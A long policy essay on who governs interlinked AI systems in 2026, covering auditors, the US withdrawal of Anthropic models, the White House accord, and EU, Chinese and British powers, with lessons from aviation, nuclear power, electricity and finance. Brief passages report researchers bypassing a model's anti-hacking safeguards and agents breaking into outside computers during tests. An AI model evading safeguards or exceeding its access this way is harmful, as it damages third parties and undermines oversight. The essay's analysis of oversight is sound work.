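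Auditors can also be a common cause of failure. METR has assessed all four of the largest American developers in its pilot, so a blind spot in its methods could recur at each of them. OpenAI's four assessors bring different skills, but each studies a different question, so one may not catch another's mistake. At least some important claims should go to two auditors who use different methods and do not see each other's results until both have finished.

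An auditor of dependencies would need to see which models, cloud services, software tools and testing contractors each firm relies on, listed under consistent names or identifiers. It would also need access to suppliers and deployers as well as developers. In the case of the 400 companies with one faulty email tool, an audit of the model's developer might miss the flaw, so the auditor would have to examine the tool's supplier and find out how quickly the supplier's customers installed the fix.

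The auditor would also need permission to run tests across several companies. For example, it could have a developer withdraw a model for ten minutes at a quiet hour and see which banks' assistants switch to a working substitute. The participants would have to agree beforehand on which services to exempt and who pays for any damage. Because many of them compete, the auditor would have to combine their records in a secure place and report shared weaknesses without revealing one company's secrets to another.

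No single company can authorise an audit of the whole network. Anthropic can give METR access to its own offices, but not to those of a cloud provider or the banks that use Claude. The auditor would need either a contract with every important firm or a legal power to demand their records. If it relied on contracts alone, one large supplier could leave the audit incomplete by declining to sign. Even with complete records, the auditor would have no board to report to that was responsible for the whole network. If it found that 60 banks depended on the same untested substitute, each bank could reasonably answer that its own arrangements met the standard.

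## Which public bodies are responsible today?

An auditor who found that 60 banks relied on the same untested substitute would need to report it to someone, most obviously a government. What a public body can do about it depends on its powers. The most important here are the powers to obtain information, test systems, set standards, stop or withdraw a system, and punish. A body may have one of these without the others. If an agency can test models but not restrict them, another agency has to act on its findings. A ministry may act on poor evidence if it can withdraw a model but not test it.

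The table separates binding powers, which companies must obey, from voluntary arrangements, which they can leave.

| Power | United States (federal) | California and New York | European Union | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Mostly voluntary, though regulators can demand documents under general law | Binding on large developers (in New York from 2027) | Binding on developers of general-purpose models | Binding on services open to the public | Voluntary for developers, binding on regulated firms such as banks |
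| Test | Voluntary | New York tests what companies have made public | Binding | Binding before some public services launch | Voluntary |
| Set standards | Voluntary | Developers write their own safety frameworks, and the law holds them to these | Binding duties, with a voluntary code on how to meet them | Binding rules and a mix of mandatory and recommended standards | Guidance on AI, plus binding rules for some industries |
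| Stop or withdraw | Used once, through export controls, on a disputed legal basis | Through the courts | Binding within the EU market | Binding within China | Only through regulators of particular industries |
| Punish | General law only | Fines of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalties under cybersecurity and data laws | General and industry law only |

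### Voluntary testing in the United States

Congress has passed no law on how developers must build, test or deploy the most powerful AI systems. Representative Lori Trahan complained that "no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong" (quoted by thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*).

The main federal body for evaluating models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 the department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials said these were renegotiated agreements from Joe Biden's presidency, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). CAISI can evaluate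 models under such agreements but has no authority to restrict them. It is also underfunded and has no confirmed director, according to *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer. In May 2026 it judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. But if CAISI found such a model dangerous, no American agency could withdraw copies people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints.

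President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the intelligence and cyber agencies a larger role. It provides for a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. Trump states in the order that nothing in the section on these measures authorises mandatory licensing.

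The review concerns cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify just because it often gave dangerous medical advice. Another part of the order comes closer to governing an ecosystem. It requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities, decides which to fix first and coordinates the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse could help in a case like that of the email tool shared by 400 companies, although participation is voluntary for the AI industry and infrastructure operators.

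### How the government withdrew two models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to direct Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

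The Atlantic Council traces the decision to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence as a narrow technique that had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without such a technique. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Because the government disclosed no specific threat, outsiders can't tell whether it prevented serious harm or reacted to a false alarm.

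On 26 June the government allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain*. Lutnick then lifted the directive, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's handling flip-flopping.

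The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to chip makers whose Chinese customers might be involved in weapons programmes. No previous letter had applied to every foreigner in the world.

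It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. A foreign customer who queries Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department's export bureau has said that potential access to controlled information does not by itself count as a release, and a model's future answers do not yet exist. The department could have tried to add model weights to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the department's action against Anthropic worried developers and their customers about how readily the government might intervene.

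Export controls fit this problem badly, even if the order was lawful. They restrict who can use a model and where, but the danger came from what the model might help someone do. An American criminal could misuse Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. The episode had mixed results as a test of control. The government stopped two models within hours, but customers who had done nothing wrong waited 19 days for Fable 5 to return.

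### Is the American system voluntary?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview, at the government's request, and Sam Altman publicly called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. A developer that has just seen the government switch off a competitor's models is unlikely to refuse its requests.

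That convincingly describes the pressure on developers, though the government may not have planned it as a licensing system. Conner accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might have treated Mythos the same way. The greater concern is secrecy. An administration could give early access to its political allies or delay a competitor of a company it favours, and outsiders would have no published rule to judge it by.

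In early August the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but kept it private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). It was still unpublished in October, so it was unclear which models it covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help attackers and let developers train for it. But De Mooy points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that export rules have long combined public thresholds with classified methods. Companies could look up how strong an encryption product had to be before the rules applied, while the government's assessment techniques stayed secret. Officials could likewise publish the AI abilities that trigger a review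 without publishing the test questions.

The Atlantic Council wants Congress to make the process more predictable. CAISI would review models, and the export bureau could restrict one only after CAISI issued a written finding. This would give CAISI, which understands the models, a say in the bureau's decisions. An emergency order would require evidence of broad, ongoing harm. Congressional committees would receive that evidence within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. But requiring ongoing harm might be too strict if officials learned of a severe flaw before anyone had exploited it.

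### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. The companies promise four layers of control:

- They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment, especially in relation to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack other systems.
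- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and oversee repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for a breach, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). It gives the government none of the five powers. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common testing method. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objects that companies can "define what counts as safety". If a company publicly promised an audit and never held one, the Federal Trade Commission might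 still be able to bring a case against it under existing law for deceiving consumers.

The accord also leaves out much of the ecosystem. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon and Microsoft run two of the largest clouds that other companies' AI depends on.

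On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for carrying out the accord, according to Reuters' summary of the statement in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. Each company also "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by that date, which is a weaker promise than the others. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and they stressed the need for standards for auditing their internal controls, according to TNOnline's *EUA*.

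These dates make the accord easier to check, since by January anyone will be able to see whether a company has named its auditor. It will be harder to establish whether the auditor saw enough to find a problem. The minimum standards will also come a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might apply them.

Trump has also created a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. That task does not make it a safety regulator, though it met the accord's signatories on 3 December. The accord leaves open the possibility of its commitments later becoming law. Members of Congress have already introduced bills on independent audits, incident reports and government powers to shut models down.

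### What the states can require

California and New York impose binding duties that the federal government does not. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

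*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by Ziosi (2026), explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies know most about their models, so they design the safeguards and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check the claims. This evidence should help lawmakers write better rules later. This is a sensible start under uncertainty, but it depends on incidents being reported to the state, and the report acknowledges that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about them.

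The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model qualify only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Financial damage alone generally qualifies only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than $1 billion. An agent that broke into another company's computers during a security test and hurt nobody might therefore fall outside the reporting duty, even though the state would learn a lot from the case.

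New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state by 1 January 2027. From then on, they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state has also launched a testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the programme can study only what companies have disclosed publicly. Its scientists have no right to examine models that developers use only internally, so they could find faults only in released ones.

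Besides the auditor laws described earlier, California can act through executive orders and lawsuits. Its governor has issued Executive Order N-9-26 on AI, but such orders mainly direct state agencies and do not usually create new duties for private companies. The state has also sued OpenAI. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and can end in a court order, but it is slow and covers one defendant at a time.

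### The European Commission's new powers

The European Union has the broadest binding powers over general-purpose models among the Western jurisdictions compared here. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models, mainly through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model within the EU. It can fine developers that refuse. The rules also apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU.

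Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Unlike California's law, the code treats the theft of model weights as reportable even if nobody was hurt.

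The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, after the hacking incidents described earlier. In October The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models. It also reported that some lawyers argue the law does not cover this testing because of an exemption for research.

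The dispute is about what counts as research. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so that laboratories can experiment without meeting the rules for finished products. But the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions". A company could argue that it tested its agents in a closed environment and never planned a trial outside it. The Commission could answer that the agents acted on real computers whose owners had not agreed to take part. The company's reading probably fits the wording better, since lawmakers seem to have had planned trials in mind, but the Commission's fits the purpose of protecting the public. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale during the test.

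If the lawyers are right, the Commission could withdraw a model from sale but would have little power over the stage at which some of the most serious recent incidents happened.

### China's regulators

In China, the Cyberspace Administration (CAC) leads regulation of AI services that the public uses. It issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) with six other bodies, including the ministries responsible for industry, science and the police. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. Regulators can inspect providers, require them to explain their training data and order them to suspend a service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to block it.

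TC260, the committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework, drafts the technical standards. Some are mandatory, such as the one on labelling AI-generated content, but many are only recommended. Several organisations take part in testing, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (part of the industry ministry) and the national computer emergency centre. Reporting deadlines for cybersecurity incidents are much shorter than in California. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour.

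Chinese regulators thus hold all five powers, mostly in binding form. However, they also use these powers to control political content, and users have few independent ways to challenge a decision. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public, so China, like the EU, leaves much of a developer's internal research outside its main AI rules.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

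The UK's AI Security Institute has some of the strongest technical expertise of any public body, but little legal power. The government created it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology without a statute of its own. Developers give it access by agreement, and it cannot order them to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Anthropic says the institute and several other organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before launch.

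This arrangement also depends on the US government. The June directive applied to every foreign national, which, as written, included British government testers. If the secret US framework restricts what developers may share with other governments, the institute could lose access to a new model even when the developer wants its help.

Britain has regulators with binding powers over particular industries. The Financial Conduct Authority could require Starling Bank to stop offering its AI assistant, for example, but it couldn't order Google to change the model behind the assistant.

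### Across borders

International bodies mostly organise discussion and collect evidence. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise AI research each year without prescribing policy. The panel cannot demand companies' records. The General Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which cannot bind governments. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 member states invited, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

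China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. China says its purpose is to coordinate development, governance rules and technical standards. Such an organisation can bind only the states that join it, and only as far as its founding agreement allows, so it could not inspect an American developer without American consent.

A network of national AI institutes, formed in 2024, does more technical work. Its members include the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Members have tested models together and compared methods, which helps them detect errors in each other's evaluations. Joining the network gives an institute no new powers at home, so CAISI and the British institute still depend on developers' consent.

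Governments also disagree about whether to go further. At the UN in September 2026, Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wanted every country to follow the same principles and standards. Trump and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating AI pre-emptively. Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

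Governments that reached an agreement would still need to know whether the others were keeping it. Some researchers propose using AI chips to check. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes a way to verify limits on training large models. Each advanced chip would occasionally record a trace of the weights it was processing. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to check that the results matched the traces. This would let them confirm how the developer had used its chips without constant monitoring.

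Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a hidden run used 1% of a country's chips, a sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But this requires a complete register of chips and traces that nobody can forge, and smuggled or older chips might be unregistered and lack such traces. The method also verifies training rather than use, so it could reveal that a company had trained a forbidden model but not that an agent was paying the wrong people.

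Other proposals would make chips stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their permission to run. The authority would then also have the power to stop systems, which would make choosing it much more contentious. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Few governments would want to buy chips that gave a foreign rival another way to cut off their AI systems.

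### A failure that crosses three jurisdictions

Suppose a California developer updates a model that many companies use. One of them is a licensed payments company in Dublin, which offers an assistant to small shops in Kenya through a local partner. After the update, the assistant sometimes confuses suppliers with similar names and pays the wrong one. It makes 20 wrong payments an hour, averaging $80 each. The Dublin company takes ten days to notice the errors and another five to trace them to the model. By then the assistant has made 7,200 wrong payments, worth $576,000.

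The developer probably does not have to report the failure in California, because nobody has been hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion. In the EU, serious harm to property can count as a serious incident, but it is unclear whether thousands of small losses outside Europe would qualify. The developer also could not report them until it learned of them. The assistant probably does not fall under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Dublin company must tell its Irish supervisor if the failure counts as a major IT incident under EU financial rules, and the Kenyan partner must follow whatever reporting rules apply to its licence.

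| Who | What they may do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Restore the old version for every customer | It may not know about the fault |
| The Dublin company | Suspend the assistant | It controls only its own product |
| The Irish supervisor | Order the company to act | It has no general power over the developer |
| The European Commission | Demand the developer's documents and evaluate the model | It can restrict the model only in the EU and needs evidence of a serious systemic risk |
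| CAISI | Test the model | It cannot order a change |
| The US Commerce Department | Try to cut off foreign access | This would stop every foreign user's service, and its legal authority is disputed |
| Kenyan authorities | Act against the local partner | They have no practical way to compel the developer to hand over its records |

The company in Dublin can therefore stop the payments as soon as it understands the problem, and its supervisor can make it do so. The larger gap is in how soon companies are warned. Suppose a company in Brazil using the same model had noticed the error on the second day and told the developer. If the developer had immediately warned its other customers, the Dublin company could have stopped after 960 wrong payments. The AI Act requires developers to keep their documentation up to date for companies that build on their models, but it sets no deadline for passing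 on a newly discovered fault. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report incidents to the state, not to customers abroad.

Each authority would see only part of the failure. The Irish supervisor might know about one company, Kenyan officials might hear complaints about a local business, and a Brazilian regulator might receive a report about what looked like a separate mistake. None of the bodies described here has a duty to add up the losses across countries or find out whether they have a common cause. The shops could ask the partner or the Dublin company for their money back, but if both refused, no public body would be responsible for compensating them.

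## What could AI governance copy from aviation, nuclear power, electricity and finance?

Aviation, nuclear power, electricity and finance all have institutions that deal with failures involving more than one company, and AI mostly lacks such institutions. Governments or companies set up most of these institutions after disasters, and each depends on conditions that AI may not meet.

### Aviation: why three jobs need three bodies

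The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Test flights could never confirm that a design meets the target of one catastrophic failure, such as the loss of all flight controls, per billion flight hours, so engineers work out which combinations of faults could cause the catastrophe, calculate its probability from the failure rates of the parts, and look for single causes that could make several parts fail. The FAA also requires flight-critical software to behave deterministically, as Rabanser and colleagues note, a requirement few AI agents could meet.

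A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not impose them. Keeping it separate from the FAA matters because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to an accident. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. By then the FAA had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. The Boeing employees who did this work were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but in internal surveys 39% reported "undue pressure" from management. An investigator inside the FAA would have had to criticise their own agency for delegating so much.

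Confidential reporting covers mistakes that have not yet killed anyone. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

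Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that NASA runs the system on the FAA's behalf. NASA has no power over anyone's licence, and its analysts remove names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

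*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) proposes a global database of AI incidents in finance that draws on the aviation system. A similar database could have helped AI developers this year, when one testing contractor's misconfigurations led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If staff at all three had reported to one neutral office, it could have matched the cases.

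However, the FAA's promise not to punish pilots is valuable to them because they could otherwise lose their licences. An AI engineer usually has no licence, and is more likely to fear being fired or sued for revealing secrets. A regulator's promise would do little to prevent either, so an AI version would need to give engineers legal protection against their employers.

### Nuclear power: inspection by competitors and colleagues

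The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and checks that they comply with federal rules. One of its benchmarks is fewer than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With about 94 reactors, that would still allow roughly one such accident a century.

In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the utilities decided that complying with the rules was not enough and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It now has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million from their dues, and about 375 staff, including employees on loan from utilities. The NRC has published a detailed description of how INPO works. INPO visits each plant about every two years. For a full peer review, about 18 to 25 experts, including people doing the same jobs at other plants, examine everything from maintenance to fire protection and watch operating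 crews handle simulated emergencies. Between full reviews, a smaller team visits, gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the utility's chief executive. INPO then checks whether the plant has fixed its weaknesses, and monitors performance data between visits.

The results are kept within the industry, but other utilities see them. The chief executives meet several times a year, and they must attend when INPO's plant evaluations are on the agenda, according to Claims Journal (2010). An executive whose plant has done badly must answer for it at these meetings. If a utility still refuses to improve, INPO can go to the utility's board and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. By 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend a member, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), but suspension would have made it harder for the utility to get insurance.

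Operators accept all this mainly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant. They also have money at stake, because the industry's mutual insurer sees the evaluations, which affect members' rates. Confidentiality makes staff more willing to talk frankly, but it has a limit. If INPO learns of a breach that a utility is legally required to report but has not, INPO must make sure the NRC is told.

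INPO's record is good. In the early 1980s a typical plant shut down automatically six times a year, but by 2007 most had no automatic shutdowns. Not all of this improvement is due to INPO, because regulation also changed after Three Mile Island. INPO's reviews have also missed serious problems. In 2002, after more than two decades of peer review, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel.

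*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary industry bodies can help govern frontier AI. Developers already have one, the Frontier Model Forum. An AI equivalent of INPO would go much further. Engineers from Google and OpenAI would spend weeks inside Anthropic, and Anthropic's chief executive would have to explain a poor score to the chief executives of Google and OpenAI.

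AI developers' fates are less closely tied than those of nuclear operators. A disaster at one developer might bring strict laws for all of them, but it might also send that developer's customers to a rival. Even in nuclear power, the sense of a common fate is weakening. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit.

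Insurance is a weak governance tool in AI too, because insurers are pulling back from covering AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Lawmakers could strengthen it by borrowing from nuclear liability law, which can direct claims to the operator and require the operator to carry insurance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to do this.

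### Electricity: from voluntary rules to binding ones

Davis-Besse belonged to FirstEnergy, an Ohio company that also played a central role in the blackout of 14 August 2003. Several of its power lines sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed. A software fault had silenced the alarms in its control room, and the operators did not know the alarms had failed for more than an hour. The failures then cascaded across the grid, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

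The body that is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) already had standards for situations like this, but following them was voluntary. An American and Canadian task force found several violations and recommended making the standards mandatory. Congress did so in 2005, and the first 83 became binding in the United States in June 2007. Industry experts still draft and vote on each standard. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can then approve it or send it back, and can order NERC to address a subject it has neglected. The law allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

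This arrangement uses the industry's expertise without letting companies ignore the result. It works because NERC can identify the companies it must regulate, which all own, operate or use the main power system. NERC combines elements of two of the models RAND outlines for AI security: government-enforced standards and an industry consortium that certifies companies.

Two rules make grid reliability measurable. The first, known as N-1, requires the grid to survive the loss of any one major component, such as a power station or a transmission line, without cascading failures. Planners simulate each loss in turn. After a real loss, operators must quickly adjust the system so that it could survive another. In 2003 they had 30 minutes to do this, and FirstEnergy missed the deadline.

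The second is a planning target, used in many regions, of having enough generating capacity that demand exceeds supply on no more than one day in ten years, on average. A day counts even if the shortage lasts only an hour or two. The target does not cover power cuts caused by a storm bringing down the wires in one street, although many customers lose power this way.

Both rules can fail when many components have the same weakness. In February 2021, severe cold stopped many power stations and gas supplies in Texas at the same time, leaving millions of people without electricity.

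### A hundred hospitals and one model provider

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI assistants that all depend on one provider's model. In the busiest hour, each hospital sends the model 100 requests. Thirty of these, such as picking out urgent scans, are essential because a delay could harm a patient. If the provider fails, each hospital's staff can do 10 of the 30 by hand, and the hospital has a contract to send the other 20 to a second provider.

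If the first provider fails, all the hospitals will switch at once and send the second provider 2,000 essential requests an hour. If it has spare capacity for only 1,500, then 500 requests an hour will go unanswered, and the hospitals as a group will fail the N-1 test even though each one passes when tested alone.

A health authority could pay the second provider to reserve more capacity, or train staff to do 15 essential tasks an hour by hand instead of 10. Using more providers also makes the reserve cheaper. When two providers share the work, each must be able to carry all of it if the other fails, so together they need capacity for 200% of demand. With three, any two must be able to carry it all, which takes 150%, and with five the total falls to 125%.

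The hospitals would also have to switch quickly, because a four-hour switch at the busiest time of day would create a backlog of 8,000 essential requests. After the switch, they would again depend on a single provider, so a rule like the grid's would require them to arrange another reserve promptly. They would also need to know what the two providers share. If both rent the same cloud, the hospitals must be able to keep working without that cloud.

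The loss could last much longer than a technical fault. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, customers waited 19 days for it. Staff who can do essential work by hand for an afternoon may not manage it for 19 days.

The target of one day in ten years could apply to the essential requests. If the main provider has an outage on one day a year, a backup that works nine times out of ten would just meet the target. To be 95% confident that the backup is this reliable, the hospitals would need 29 drills in a row without a failure. At one drill a month, this would take almost two and a half years, and either provider might have replaced its model several times by then.

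AI services differ from the grid in two ways that matter here. A megawatt from one power station can replace a megawatt from another, but a second model may give a different result for the same scan, so each hospital would have to test both models on its own work. Grid operators can also usually detect that a power station has stopped. If an update makes a model miss one kind of fracture, the model keeps producing results and nothing triggers the switch to the backup, so N-1, which protects patients against outages, gives them hardly any protection against such errors.

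### Finance: testing the whole system

Financial supervisors have more experience with failures that hit many institutions at once. In a bank stress test, the supervisor describes an imaginary crisis, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and estimates what each large bank would lose. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital against $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. If the scenario costs it $6 billion, its capital would fall to 4% of those assets, below a typical minimum of 4.5%. The supervisor can then make the bank raise more capital or pay out less to shareholders.

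In early 2009, when investors could not tell which banks were sound, American authorities tested the 19 largest banking groups and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Publishing the results helped restore confidence, partly because the government was ready to provide the capital if investors would not. A test works best when the supervisor has comparable data, an agreed measure of strength and the power to act on the results.

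Supervisors also impose extra duties on banks whose failure would damage the whole system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities in 24 countries and jurisdictions, publishes a list of such banks every year. It considers how large and connected each bank is, and how easily others could replace its services. Banks on the list must hold more capital and plan for their own orderly failure.

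Some of this thinking now extends to AI suppliers. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a British survey in which outside companies supplied 33% of financial firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% two years earlier. The three most common model providers made up 44% of those that firms named, up from 18%. Firms rated only about 16% of the uses supplied by others as highly material, so the dependence was growing faster than the immediate danger. But these figures were collected before banks gave agents to their customers.

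The FSB found that authorities had made more progress on counting suppliers than on judging whether a bank could replace them. It suggests tracking how many critical services depend on each supplier, how long it would take to switch, and how much switching would cost. The same figures would be enough to answer most of the questions in the hospital example.

By 2026 the warnings were stronger. In April the Bank of England said it was testing whether AI could cause "herding" that worsens a market sell-off. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the committee also criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into Britain's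 regime for critical third parties before the end of the year. This regime lets financial regulators supervise important suppliers directly.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* sets out three scenarios for AI and cyberattacks. In the best, defenders stay ahead of attackers, but perhaps only by relying on a handful of AI companies, and that concentration could become dangerous. In the middle scenario, large firms defend themselves well, but an attack on a common supplier, or a precautionary shutdown at that supplier, affects several of them at once. In the worst, software flaws build up faster than anyone can fix them, and disruption spreads through payments and trading. The Bank is adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and expects to give more weight to simultaneous failures at many firms.

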